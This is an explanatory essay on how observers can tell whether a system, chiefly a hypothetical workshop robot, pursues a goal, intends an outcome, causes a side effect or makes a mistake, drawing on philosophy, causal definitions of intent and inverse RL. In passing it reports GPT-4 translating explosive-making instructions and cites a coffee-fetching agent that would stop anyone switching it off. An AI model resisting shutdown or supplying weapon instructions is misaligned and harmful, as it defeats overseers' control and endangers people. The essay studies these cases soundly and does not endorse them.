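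Tugby explains why it is hard to define goal-directedness by what a system would do. Suppose a cat is waiting for a mouse, but whenever one appeared, the cat's owner would offer the cat salmon, which it likes better. The cat would then never chase a mouse, even though it is waiting for one. Saying that the cat would catch the mouse unless an obstacle got in the way doesn't solve the problem, because nobody could list every possible obstacle. If an obstacle is anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, the claim is true of every cat, and even of every stone. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may instead be a real property of a system, which explains what the system would do.

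The robot's designers can leave that question open because they need evidence of a goal rather than a definition of one. The salmon example shows that a single trial can mislead, so if the robot ignores a cylinder, the designers should check whether something else drew the arm away. The cream example is less of a problem for someone who can experiment. If the smell of mouse moves to another hole and the cat follows, then mice, rather than cream, explain where it crouches.

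### The robot that shoots at blue

Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, raised a different doubt in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011). His robot fires at whatever looks blue to its camera, including a hologram it cannot destroy. He then imagines fitting the camera with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things look blue. The robot doesn't resist the lens or try to remove it, and then shoots at yellow things.

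An observer could keep attributing a goal to the robot by describing that goal more carefully, perhaps as minimising whatever currently registers as blue, except in holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, which means adding terms until it fits every known point, with no reason to expect it to fit the next one. He thinks the robot only executes its program and never had the goal of killing enemies in blue uniforms, though the government department that ordered it may have.

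A commenter, Richard, disagreed. He thought that knowing a robot's program doesn't show that it lacks a goal, any more than knowing that it is made of atoms does. He relied on control theory, where a *control system* acts to keep some quantity, the *controlled variable*, close to a set value. For Alexander's robot, the controlled variable is the number of blue objects and the set value is zero. Each shot normally brings the number closer to zero. A hologram is a disturbance that the robot cannot correct. Richard compared asking whether the robot is still a control system to asking whether a table with a broken leg is still a table.

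Alexander replied that the robot only responds to a stimulus, since it sees blue and fires. Richard answered that a thermostat outside its room does the same, because its switch opens and closes as the sensor warms and cools. In the room, the switch affects the temperature that the sensor measures, so the thermostat keeps that temperature steady. If someone puts a candle next to the sensor, the rest of the room gets colder, which would be very puzzling to an experimenter who didn't know about the thermostat.

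Richard is right that we can miss what a mechanism does in its surroundings if we study it on its own. But his account makes it very easy to attribute a goal to a system. The robot with the fixed response pushes at curved outlines and usually clears them from the table. By Richard's reasoning, its goal is to have no curved outlines in view, and the ring painted on the felt is a disturbance it can't overcome.

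Alexander required a goal to stay the same in every context and to make the system protect it. By this standard, a robot whose goal was to kill terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, since otherwise more terrorists would survive. If its goal were to see no blue, it would shoot its own camera once and then do nothing. This standard seems too strict, because a dog can want its dinner without trying to stop a vet from changing its appetite. Another commenter noted that systems need not pursue their goals efficiently.

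A more useful standard is whether the system changes its behaviour when reaching the outcome requires it. A thermostat meets this standard to a small extent, because it runs the heating for longer on a cold day. But if an electrician rewired its switch to the air conditioning, the thermostat would keep cooling a cold room. Alexander's robot and the robot with the fixed response do worse, since each can do only one thing and does it whether or not it works.

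### Reaching the same end from different places

Philosophers of science had already tried to make this standard precise. Ernest Nagel counted a system's behaviour as *plastic* if it reaches an outcome by different routes or from different starting positions, and *persistent* if it corrects for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A falcon's hunting is both, because the bird can start from anywhere in a field and changes course when its prey does. Under Alex Flint's similar, more recent test, a system is optimising if it tends to end up in the same small set of states from many different starting points, even when something disturbs it along the way.

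The designers could start the cylinder in twenty different places and knock it back towards the middle once in each trial. A robot whose goal is to get the cylinder onto the floor would still get it over an edge, but a robot with a fixed response would succeed only when the cylinder was within one push of the edge the robot faced.

A marble in a bowl passes the same test, though nobody thinks it has a goal. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and returns when someone knocks it away. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, follows Nagel's attempts to exclude such cases. Nagel proposed that at least two independent variables must govern the behaviour of a goal-directed system. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. In case the rule requires two independent restoring forces, he puts a magnet under a steel pendulum,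 so that gravity and magnetism both pull it back.

Nagel also suggested that the system's own structure must produce the balance between disturbance and correction. The governor on a steam engine meets this condition, since it stops regulating the speed once someone disconnects it. The marble in the bowl meets it just as well, since it no longer returns to the bottom once someone smashes the bowl. Bedau concludes that the approach fails because it tries to describe goals without reference to value. Evaluative theorists of desire would probably agree, but their condition would be hard to test on a robot arm.

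If the workshop table slopes, the cylinders will behave like the marble. Each will roll to the floor from any starting point, and will roll there again after someone puts it back. The table and cylinder would pass Flint's test without any help from the arm, so the designers should repeat the trials with the arm switched off.

Testing whether a system can take a detour helps to tell a goal from a fixed response. A marble in a bowl always rolls downhill, so a small dent in the side can trap it above the bottom. Suppose the designers fix a short raised lip to the part of the table edge nearest the cylinder. A robot with the goal of getting the cylinder onto the floor can move it sideways, away from the nearest point on the edge, and push it off beyond the end of the lip. A robot with a fixed response of pushing towards the nearest point on the edge drives the cylinder into the lip. But a system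 with a goal may also fail this test because it can't plan ahead, as with a wasp that keeps flying into a window pane beside an open door and may well have the goal of getting out.

### Changing what actions do

Rohin Shah describes two tic-tac-toe programs in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. One looks up its moves in a table, and it fails under the reversed rules only because it has no table for them. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds a nought or a cross, so the board has at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. A programmer could therefore easily add a second table and a switch between the two, and the program would then pass.

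Storing a response for every layout is much harder for a workshop. If the cylinder, the tray and the lip can each be in any of 10,000 places, there are 10¹² layouts, even with the same surface. The designers can make a stored table of responses a very unlikely explanation of the robot's behaviour by changing several things at once, in combinations that did not occur in training.

Checking whether a program runs a search is an unreliable way to tell whether it has a goal. Shah mentions a program that searches through its possible actions for one that begins with the letter A, and he doesn't want to call this a goal. People often have goals, but he thinks they don't choose their actions by consulting a goal built into the brain. He adds that someone could always describe the program with the stored moves as trying to follow its table. Shah excludes such "goals" too, though he says he doesn't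 know how to draw the line in theory.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues specify that the experimenter should change how the system's decisions affect the world. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) reports their informal definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if it were aware that its decisions affected the world differently. The designers might reverse a motor so that a command to push left moves the arm right. A robot with the floor goal would start giving the opposite command once it noticed the change. A robot with a fixed response would not adapt, just as a thermostat would not adapt to being wired to the air conditioning instead of the heating.

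The condition about awareness matters because a robot that doesn't know the motor is reversed will push the wrong way at first, whatever its goal. The designers have to give it a chance to find out. But if they do this by restarting its training, even a robot with a fixed response may learn a new push that works with the reversed motor. That would show that the robot *together with its training process* adapts. To learn about the finished robot, the designers have to keep the network's weights fixed, but they may then underestimate a robot that can adapt only through further training.

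Kenton and colleagues draw the situation as a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others. The graph separates the events in a trial, such as a push, from the mechanisms behind them, such as the policy that selects the push. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that someone has to label the two kinds of variable by hand, and that the method gives only a yes-or-no answer.

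Researchers still use the definition despite this. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* bases *functional agency* on it, and notes that the conditions for agency in AI research are much looser than those for human agency. Functional agency concerns how a system behaves, not whether it has experiences. A robot that adapted to the reversed motor would therefore meet Kenton and colleagues' definition, but that would not convince an evaluative theorist that it desires anything.

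### Comparing an agent with a device

A real robot will probably take some detours and miss others, so the designers need a way to weigh mixed results. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, do this by comparing two descriptions of a system. A *device* description directly specifies the output for each input, while an *agent* description specifies the system's goal and derives its actions from that.

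They average over many possible devices to get a probability for the observed behaviour, *M*(device), and over many possible goals to get *M*(agent). If both kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent, given the behaviour) = *M*(agent) / (*M*(agent) + *M*(device)).

Suppose the designers move the lip round the table ten times, so that it always blocks the edge nearest the cylinder, and the robot takes the cylinder round it every time. Under the agent model, each detour has a probability of 0.9, because an agent sometimes makes mistakes. Under the device model, each has a probability of 0.5, because a push that ignores the lip might still carry the cylinder past it. Each detour therefore multiplies the odds of an agent by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and ten detours multiply them by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. If the odds were even at the start, the probability of an agent rises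 to 99.7%. If an observer initially thought a device a hundred times more likely than an agent, it rises to about 78%.

Each missed detour lowers the odds sharply, multiplying them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. With nine detours and one miss, the combined factor is about 40, and with seven detours and three misses it is about 0.5, which slightly favours the device. These figures assume an agent error rate fixed in advance at 10%. Orseau and colleagues instead average over every possible error rate. With two possible results per trial, that gives ten detours in a row a probability of 1/11 for an agent. The probability for a device is still 1/1,024, so the odds rise by a factor of 93 instead of 357.

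The choice of device matters even more. Suppose the device swings the arm to the left whenever the arm meets resistance, and gives each detour a probability of 0.95. It predicts the ten detours better than the agent model does, and the factor falls to about 0.58. Orseau and colleagues discuss a way to penalise such tailored rules, in which each extra bit in a model's description halves its initial weight. If the new device's description is ten bits longer than the agent's, its weight is 1,024 times smaller, and the comparison favours the agent by nearly 600 to 1.

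Description length also explains how they classify some familiar examples. A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws predict the curve of its fall and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when cold" and "keep the room at this temperature" are about equally short. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device would take a huge list of numbers, while stating its goal of winning takes only a few words.

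This method can classify a very large lookup table as an agent if the table's entries serve some simple goal. Orseau and colleagues consider this reasonable because they want to compute which description is better for an observer. The method is still open to Williams's objection about creatures that run on such tables.

One test of the method used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent had one balloon as its goal. Each possible device chose its next move based on its last move and the contents of the square in front, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. Some of the triangle's paths fitted a device better, and others fitted an agent better. The method could still recognise an agent that switched balloons, if it switched only rarely.

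With only four candidate goals, however, the calculation can't identify a triangle whose goal is to stay in a corner. A larger set of candidates raises a different problem. A program that plans how to reach a goal is also a rule from inputs to outputs, so a device can contain a planner. If computing time isn't penalised, describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that planner to the description, which limits how strongly the evidence can favour an agent. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices for computing time. But almost everything may then look like an agent, because agents' planning isn't penalised, so they suggest lowering the initial weight of agents to compensate. The final probability therefore depends partly on the penalty and initial weight the observer chooses.

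### Scoring how goal-directed a policy is

MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a goal predicts a policy, compared with random guessing. They call the result *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. The calculation starts with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it satisfies the proposed goal. For every level of success that is possible, they find the policy that reaches that level while being otherwise as random as possible. Entropy is a measure of this randomness, and maximising it avoids assuming anything about the system beyond the goal and its level of skill. They then choose whichever of these policies best predicts what the system does:

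MEG = max E[ Σ ( log *p*(*a* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ].

Here *p*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the predicting policy assigns to action *a* in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of available actions. The sum covers all the system's decisions, E is the average over its actual behaviour, and the maximum is over the predicting policies. A policy that acts completely at random scores zero.

Their main example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best predicting policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Using natural logarithms, its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gets log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest score possible for a choice between two actions.

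By the same formula, a mouse that always goes left scores zero, because it finds the cheese only half the time, so the goal of getting cheese predicts its movements no better than chance. But if the cheese were always on the left, this mouse would get the full 0.69. Similarly, a fixed response that happened to suit the original workshop table could get a high score for the floor goal, and its score would fall only when the designers moved the lip or changed the surface.

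The measure is closely related to the odds in the lip example. A robot that takes the detour 90% of the time scores 0.368 per decision, or 3.68 over ten decisions. Nine detours and one miss multiplied the odds for an agent by about 40, and the natural logarithm of that factor is also 3.68. MacDermott and colleagues likewise interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Its main limitation is that it doesn't compare the goal with a fixed response, which isn't random either. A robot that follows a simple rule, such as swinging left whenever it meets resistance, could get a high score without having any goal.

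The measure allows for weak agents, since it includes a predicting policy for every level of success. It gives zero to any system that can't affect the outcome, such as an arm too weak to move a cylinder on felt. Surprisingly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, though they describe how to make the score negative. Long tasks allow higher scores than short ones, so one robot's total over a hundred pushes isn't comparable with another's over ten.

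When nobody knows what the goal might be, MacDermott and colleagues search through a class of utility functions for the one that predicts best. The result depends on what the class contains. If it includes a function that rewards a push of exactly the usual length in the usual direction, the fixed response gets the highest possible score. This is Shah's problem with the program that "tries" to follow its table. The designers can avoid it by allowing only goals about where the objects end up, but they have to make that decision themselves. MacDermott and colleagues have also tested their algorithms only in small-scale experiments, which are much simpler than a real workshop with a camera and an arm.

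Rajcic and Søgaard claimed in 2025 that goal-directedness reflects only how well a formal model fits a system. There is some support for this, because a robot's score depends on the candidate goals and its odds of being an agent depend on the rival devices. But without choosing any of these models, the designers can find out whether the arm takes the cylinder round the lip wherever they put it, and whether it changes its commands after they reverse the motor.

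## Telling an intended outcome from a side effect or a mistake

Suppose the designers have found that the robot adapts its pushes, so it has some goal. A cylinder's fall could still be that goal, a means to it, a side effect, or a mistake. The robot may or may not foresee a side effect. A mistake happens because the robot is aiming at something else and acting on a false belief.

The designers can't tell from the number of falls whether they are an intended outcome, a side effect or a mistake, because a side effect may happen every time and an intended outcome may be unlikely. In a legal example that Ashton (2021) discusses in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, an assassin shoots from so far away that he will probably miss, but if he hits, he intended to hit.

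### The vase on the way to the door

In the standard example of a side effect, from *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019), Alice asks a robot in a small simulated room to go to a purple door. The robot's reward function counts only being at the door, so it takes the shortest path and breaks a vase in the way. Breaking the vase isn't a mistake, because the robot predicts it will happen, and it isn't a goal either, because the reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks.

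Someone who saw only this trip couldn't tell whether the robot was heading for the door or the vase. Moving the vase into a corner would show which, because the robot would go straight to the door if its goal was to get there and to the corner if its goal was to break the vase. Leaving the vase in place and opening a longer way round would be a worse test, because a robot that doesn't care about the vase has no reason to take the longer way. It would break the vase again, and an observer might wrongly conclude that it meant to.

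Courts sometimes hold people responsible for side effects they foresee. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton describes a man who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. He doesn't aim to kill the passengers, but he knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. Lawyers say he *obliquely* intends their deaths, and in England this can be enough for murder. Under Ashton's formal definition, a side effect is obliquely intended if its probability is above a chosen threshold, either overall or assuming the plan succeeds. Because of the second condition, the definition applies even if the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding.

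This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it doesn't help the designers decide what to repair, because they need to know whether the robot would go out of its way to make cylinders fall. Ashton's definition of direct intent doesn't help with this either. Under it, an agent can directly intend a result it foresees merely because it had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause that result. Ashton defends this by saying that courts do the same when they infer a gunman's purpose from the shot. But by this standard, a robot intended to break the vase if it foresaw the breakage and could have gone round.

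### If the outcome were going to happen anyway

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that a standard textbook on multiagent systems calls the attempt to find one "the road to hell". One promising approach is to ask whether the agent would still have a reason to prefer the action it took if the outcome were going to happen whatever it did. If not, the outcome was its reason for acting.

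Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, state this in terms of the agent's beliefs and its utility function. The beliefs are probabilities over causal models, which specify what leads to what. Let EU(*a*) be the expected utility of the agent's action *a*. Let EU(*a*′ | *O* as under *a*) be the expected utility of an alternative *a*′ if the variables *O* still took the values that *a* would have given them. The agent acts in order to affect *O* if

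EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*a*′ | *O* as under *a*),

and if this stops being true when we remove any variable from *O*. The maximum is over a *reference set* of alternatives.

Suppose a robot with the floor goal gets 10 points if the cylinder ends up on the floor and loses 1 point for moving its arm. Pushing the cylinder scores 9 and keeping still scores 0, so the robot pushes. If the cylinder were going to fall anyway, keeping still would score 10, so the robot wouldn't push. The robot therefore pushes in order to make the cylinder fall, which means it intends the fall.

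Suppose the robot's goal is to put a cube in the tray, which is worth 10, and it knocks the cylinder off while reaching for the cube. Reaching gives it 9. If the cylinder were going to fall anyway, keeping still would give it 0, so it doesn't intend the fall. If the cube were going to end up in the tray anyway, keeping still would give it 10, so it intends to get the cube there. Keeping still would also give it 10 if both were going to happen anyway, but the fall doesn't affect that value. The definition requires the smallest set of variables because otherwise every side effect would count as intended when grouped with the goal.

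An agent may also have several reasons, each of which would be enough by itself. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are going to have lunch, because he gains from both deaths. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so neither death passes the test by itself. The definition therefore counts an outcome as intended if it belongs to a smallest set of outcomes that would remove the agent's reason to act if they were all going to happen anyway.

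Ward, MacDermott and colleagues refine this idea in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They compare whole policies instead of single actions, and they hold an outcome fixed only in particular circumstances. An agent with policy π intends the outcomes *Y* in the circumstances *W* if, for some alternative policy π̂,

E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π̂, with *Y* in *W* as π would have made it],

and if no smaller *Y* or *W* would do. Here *U* is the agent's total utility and E is the average over chance.

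The circumstances matter because some outcomes happen by luck. Ward and colleagues imagine a program that recommends videos and scores points when people watch. Some users fall asleep with the app running, which earns points whatever the program recommended. The program doesn't intend that watching. If passing lorries sometimes shake a cylinder off the table, a robot whose goal is to get cylinders onto the floor doesn't intend those falls either, even though they satisfy its goal.

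Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner handle luck badly because their further definition says that an agent intends the best result it considers possible. If the program earns the most points when the user is asleep, it intends that result, even though it can't make anyone fall asleep. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes, rather than intends, to win the top prize. Ward and colleagues avoid the problem in the program's case because they prove that an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision causes in its own model of the world.

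Nobody can simply read a trained network's beliefs and utilities from its weights, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone ensures that the outcome will happen anyway. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every change and switches policy only when it strictly gains. Few real robots respond that well. The robot also has to know about the change, as with the reversed motor. If it hasn't learned that the cylinder will fall anyway, it will keep pushing, and the designers will wrongly conclude that it didn't intend the falls.

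### Means, ends and the choice of variables

Making sure the cylinders will fall anyway doesn't show whether the fall is the robot's goal or a means to another goal. Suppose a sensor releases more cubes whenever something lands on the floor, and the robot has learned to drop cylinders so that it can put more cubes in the tray. If the cylinders were going to fall anyway, it would have no reason to push them, and neither would a robot whose goal was to get cylinders onto the floor. To tell the two apart, the designers need to supply the cubes without the fall, for example by releasing them by hand. A robot whose only goal is to put cubes in the tray will then leave the cylinders alone.

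Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intends the means it uses to reach a goal. In their example, a robot that fetches coffee must get beans, run the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off. It intends each step because it would skip any that was going to happen anyway. English courts have treated means in the same way. Ashton describes a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official.

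Whether something counts as a means can depend on how we describe it. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. The person who pulls the lever doesn't intend the man's death, because they would pull it even if he were going to survive. In a variant, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops before reaching the five only because it hits the man. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find that the person intends the hit but not the death if the model has a separate variable for each, but intends the death if one variable covers both. They accept that intention depends on the model.

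The same problem arises for a robot whose goal is to clear the table. If one variable records where the cylinder ends up, putting the cylinder on the floor also empties the table, so the robot intends the fall. If separate variables record leaving the table and landing on the floor, the robot intends only that the cylinder leaves the table. But the designers then have to ask what the robot would do in an impossible case, where the cylinder is on the floor without having left the table. Ashton raises this objection to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which can require assigning a utility to an insurance payout on a plane that never exploded. The designers can avoid the impossible case by building a way for cylinders to leave the table without falling.

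Which outcomes count as intended also depends on the alternatives in the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man choosing between two jobs with the same pay. The first would impress his girlfriend and the second would please his parents, and he takes the first. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with the second job, he intends only to impress her. Likewise, the designers might ask why the robot pushes a cylinder at all, or why it pushes hard rather than gently. With the mistaken tray goal, it pushes to get the cylinder into the tray, and it pushes hard because it expects the cylinder to slide.

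### Tests on a game-playing agent and a language model

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin. One agent had always found the coin at the far end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it kept heading for the end, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it hadn't intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course. They couldn't check every combination of outcomes, so the first result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason for going to the end.

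Ward and colleagues also tested the language model GPT-4. In one exchange, a user who thinks he is having a heart attack asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the researchers add that an ambulance is already on the way, it recommends the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help.

In another exchange, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if he had mentioned an apple. So by their test, it intended him to say "banana" but not "apple". When they told it that he would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered him towards "monkey".

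The test gave a strange result when applied to GPT-4. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Because its response changed when the user already had the knowledge, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised this all along, and the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

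In either case, the extra sentence changed more than what the user knew. The designers have to watch for this in the workshop too. If a lip they attach to the table hides the edge from the robot's camera, the robot may stop pushing because it can't see the edge, whatever its goal was.

Researchers still use the definition, though not always to identify a trained system's goals. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) assesses intent at the design level, where an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's structure. Nobody could use that standard to find an unintended goal in the robot, because its designers did not build it to drop cylinders.

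### Four changes to the workshop

The designers can tell the five explanations apart by making four changes, one at a time. They use the original table, where a cylinder usually rolls across the tray and over the edge behind it.

For the first change, they move the raised lip used in the detour test to the edge behind the tray, so that a rolling cylinder bounces back into the tray. For the second, they put a hatch beside the cylinder, closer than the tray but out of the usual push's path. A small lift inside the hatch carries cylinders to a shelf at table height, so the cylinders leave the table without dropping. For the third, they move the cylinders slightly to one side to clear the arm's shortest path to the cubes. For the fourth, they let the robot watch cylinders roll, with the scoring camera unplugged so that the robot isn't rewarded for anything during the lesson.

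The table assumes that the robot notices each change and understands what it does.

| Explanation | Raised lip | Hatch | Clear path to the cubes | Experience that cylinders roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor goal | Takes the cylinder round the lip and over the edge | Ignores the hatch and pushes the cylinder onto the floor | Pushes the cylinder onto the floor | Pushes the cylinder onto the floor, with fewer failures |
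| Mistaken tray goal | Pushes towards the tray; the cylinder bounces back into it and the robot leaves it there | Pushes towards the tray; the cylinder rolls onto the floor | Pushes towards the tray; the cylinder rolls onto the floor | Pushes more gently; the cylinder stays in the tray |
| Clear-table goal | Pushes firmly; the cylinder bounces into the tray and the robot leaves it there | Pushes the cylinder into the hatch | Pushes firmly; the cylinder rolls onto the floor | Pushes firmly; the cylinder rolls onto the floor |
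| Side effect | Knocks the cylinder while reaching for a cube; it bounces into the tray | Knocks the cylinder onto the floor while reaching for a cube | Takes the cube and leaves the cylinder standing | Still knocks the cylinder onto the floor while reaching for a cube |
| Fixed response | Gives the usual push; the cylinder bounces into the tray | Gives the usual push; the cylinder rolls onto the floor | Gives the usual push; the cylinder rolls onto the floor | Gives the usual push; the cylinder rolls onto the floor |

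Each change separates one explanation from the other four. The lip does this for the floor goal, the hatch for the clear-table goal, the clear path for the side effect, and the experience for the mistaken tray goal. The designers need all four changes to tell the five explanations apart. Without the hatch, for example, a robot with the clear-table goal would behave much like one with the fixed response.

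The lip also lets the robot try again. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) follows the philosopher Michael Bratman, who held that agents track whether they are achieving what they intend, but need not intend the side effects they expect. A similar test in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) is whether the agent would regard its action as a failure if the effect didn't occur. If the robot takes a cylinder back out of the tray and tries another part of the edge, it is treating a cylinder in the tray as a failure.

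The fixed response is the hardest of the five to confirm with these changes, because its only sign is that the robot keeps making the same push. A robot that had the clear-table goal but didn't understand the hatch would do the same, so the designers should first show the robot how the hatch works.

If the designers can't alter the workshop, they may have to rely on records of what the robot has already done. The method in *Intention-aware policy graphs* uses such records to estimate how likely an agent is to take each action in each state, and what usually happens next. An observer can check guesses about the agent's desires against these estimates, and look for other desires where the agent shows no apparent intention. But if the cylinders always stood in front of the cubes, the records would look the same whether the falls were a goal or a side effect. The designers would have to find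 trials in which a cylinder stood out of the way.

### Why mistakes are the hardest to identify

A robot with the intended goal and a false belief can make the same push as a robot with an unintended goal and a true belief. Suppose a push of strength 5 slides a cube 30 centimetres, into the tray, but sends a cylinder 80 centimetres, over the edge. A robot trying to get the cylinder into the tray will choose strength 5 if it expects the cylinder to slide like a cube, and a robot trying to get the cylinder onto the floor may choose the same strength if it knows that the cylinder rolls.

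Now both robots watch a cylinder roll 80 centimetres after a push of strength 5. If distance is proportional to strength, the robot that wants the cylinder in the tray should reduce its push to 5 × 30/80, or about 1.9, while the other robot has no reason to change its push.

An observer can test a claim about a system's goal only together with assumptions about what the system believes. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, treat a system's goal and the environment it supposedly believes it is in as a pair that can't easily be separated.

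Even a robot whose goal is to get cylinders onto the floor may knock one off the table by mistake. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, but becomes so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him in this way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, the robot might bump a cylinder it hadn't detected.

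Observers can sometimes find evidence of a false belief without looking inside a system. McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, imagine a scientist with no notion of beliefs or goals who is studying an unfamiliar blob. In each trial, a ball rolls down a rugged slope and drops out of one of two chutes within five seconds. In over 90% of trials, the blob is under the correct chute by then. From the blob's starting point and top speed, the scientist can work out that it must already be on the correct side after three seconds.

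So far she can treat the correct chute as a goal without mentioning beliefs, and the blob might simply be drawn to the ball as if by a magnet. She then closes a lead-lined box around the slope and uses a magnetic field to divert the ball to the other chute. If nothing about this change can reach the blob, it should move as it would have without the field and go to the *wrong* chute, which it does. To predict this, she has to consider where the ball would have come out if the situation were as the blob's information suggests. That imagined situation functions as the blob's belief, and being under the ball functions as its goal.

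McGregor and Chrisley claim only that treating the blob as if it had beliefs and goals predicts what it does, not that it really has them. Their method also depends on knowing what information can reach the system. The designers can meet this condition by covering the robot's camera just before a push and then moving the tray. If the robot pushes the cylinder towards the tray's old position, that is evidence that it was aiming for the tray and had a false belief about where the tray was. The designers can't meet the condition for the robot's expectation about rolling, because they didn't create that expectation and don't know what the robot has learned from earlier falls.

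Observers can look for signs of learning in the original test by comparing the first twenty cylinders with the last twenty. If the robot's goal is to put the cylinders in the tray and it can learn from what it sees, fewer should fall as the test goes on. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a stricter check, which is whether the system's internal states can be interpreted as beliefs about hidden parts of the environment, and whether the system acts optimally for its goal given those beliefs.

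If the robot can't learn once its training ends, it will keep pushing cylinders off the table at the same rate even if each fall is a mistake. Further training could teach it how cylinders roll, but could also change its goal, so a gentler push after retraining wouldn't prove that its original goal was to get the cylinders into the tray.

Moving the tray in full view would still give the designers some evidence. If the robot pushes the cylinders toward the tray's new position each time, but always too hard, its goal is probably to get them into the tray, and it misjudges how far they roll. Its goal could instead be to make each cylinder cross the tray on its way to the floor. That goal is more elaborate, but if the robot can't learn, its pushes on this table may never rule it out.

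## Inferring the goal from choices, and why many goals fit

The designers have been comparing explanations that somebody first had to think of. Computer scientists have also started from an agent's behaviour and calculated every goal that would explain it. Stating the problem mathematically lets them prove how much an observer could learn about a goal from behaviour alone.

### Computing a reward function from behaviour

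*Inverse reinforcement learning* reverses the usual problem of finding a policy that earns a high score under a given reward function. It starts with the policy and looks for reward functions that would make it a good one. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace the question to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the best way of controlling a machine reveals what the controller was trying to minimise. They add that any reward function that fits may be enough to imitate an agent in its current environment, but not to predict what it will do in others.

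The calculation needs a list of *states*, the situations the agent can be in, and a list of *actions*. For each action in each state, it needs the probability of every possible next state. The reward function gives each state a score. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose a cylinder can be on the table, in the tray or on the floor. Once in the tray or on the floor, it stays there. The robot can push hard or gently. A hard push sends the cylinder to the floor with probability 0.9, and a gentle push does so with probability 0.1. Otherwise the cylinder lands in the tray. The robot always pushes hard.

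Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their condition as

(*P*<sub>π</sub> − *P*<sub>a</sub>)(*I* − γ*P*<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>*R* ≥ 0 for every action *a*.

Here *R* lists the rewards of the states, and *I* is the identity matrix. *P*<sub>π</sub> holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and *P*<sub>a</sub> holds those for action *a*. (*I* − γ*P*<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>*R* gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward an agent collects by starting there and following the policy. So the policy is optimal if, in every state, it leads to next states worth at least as much on average as those any other action leads to.

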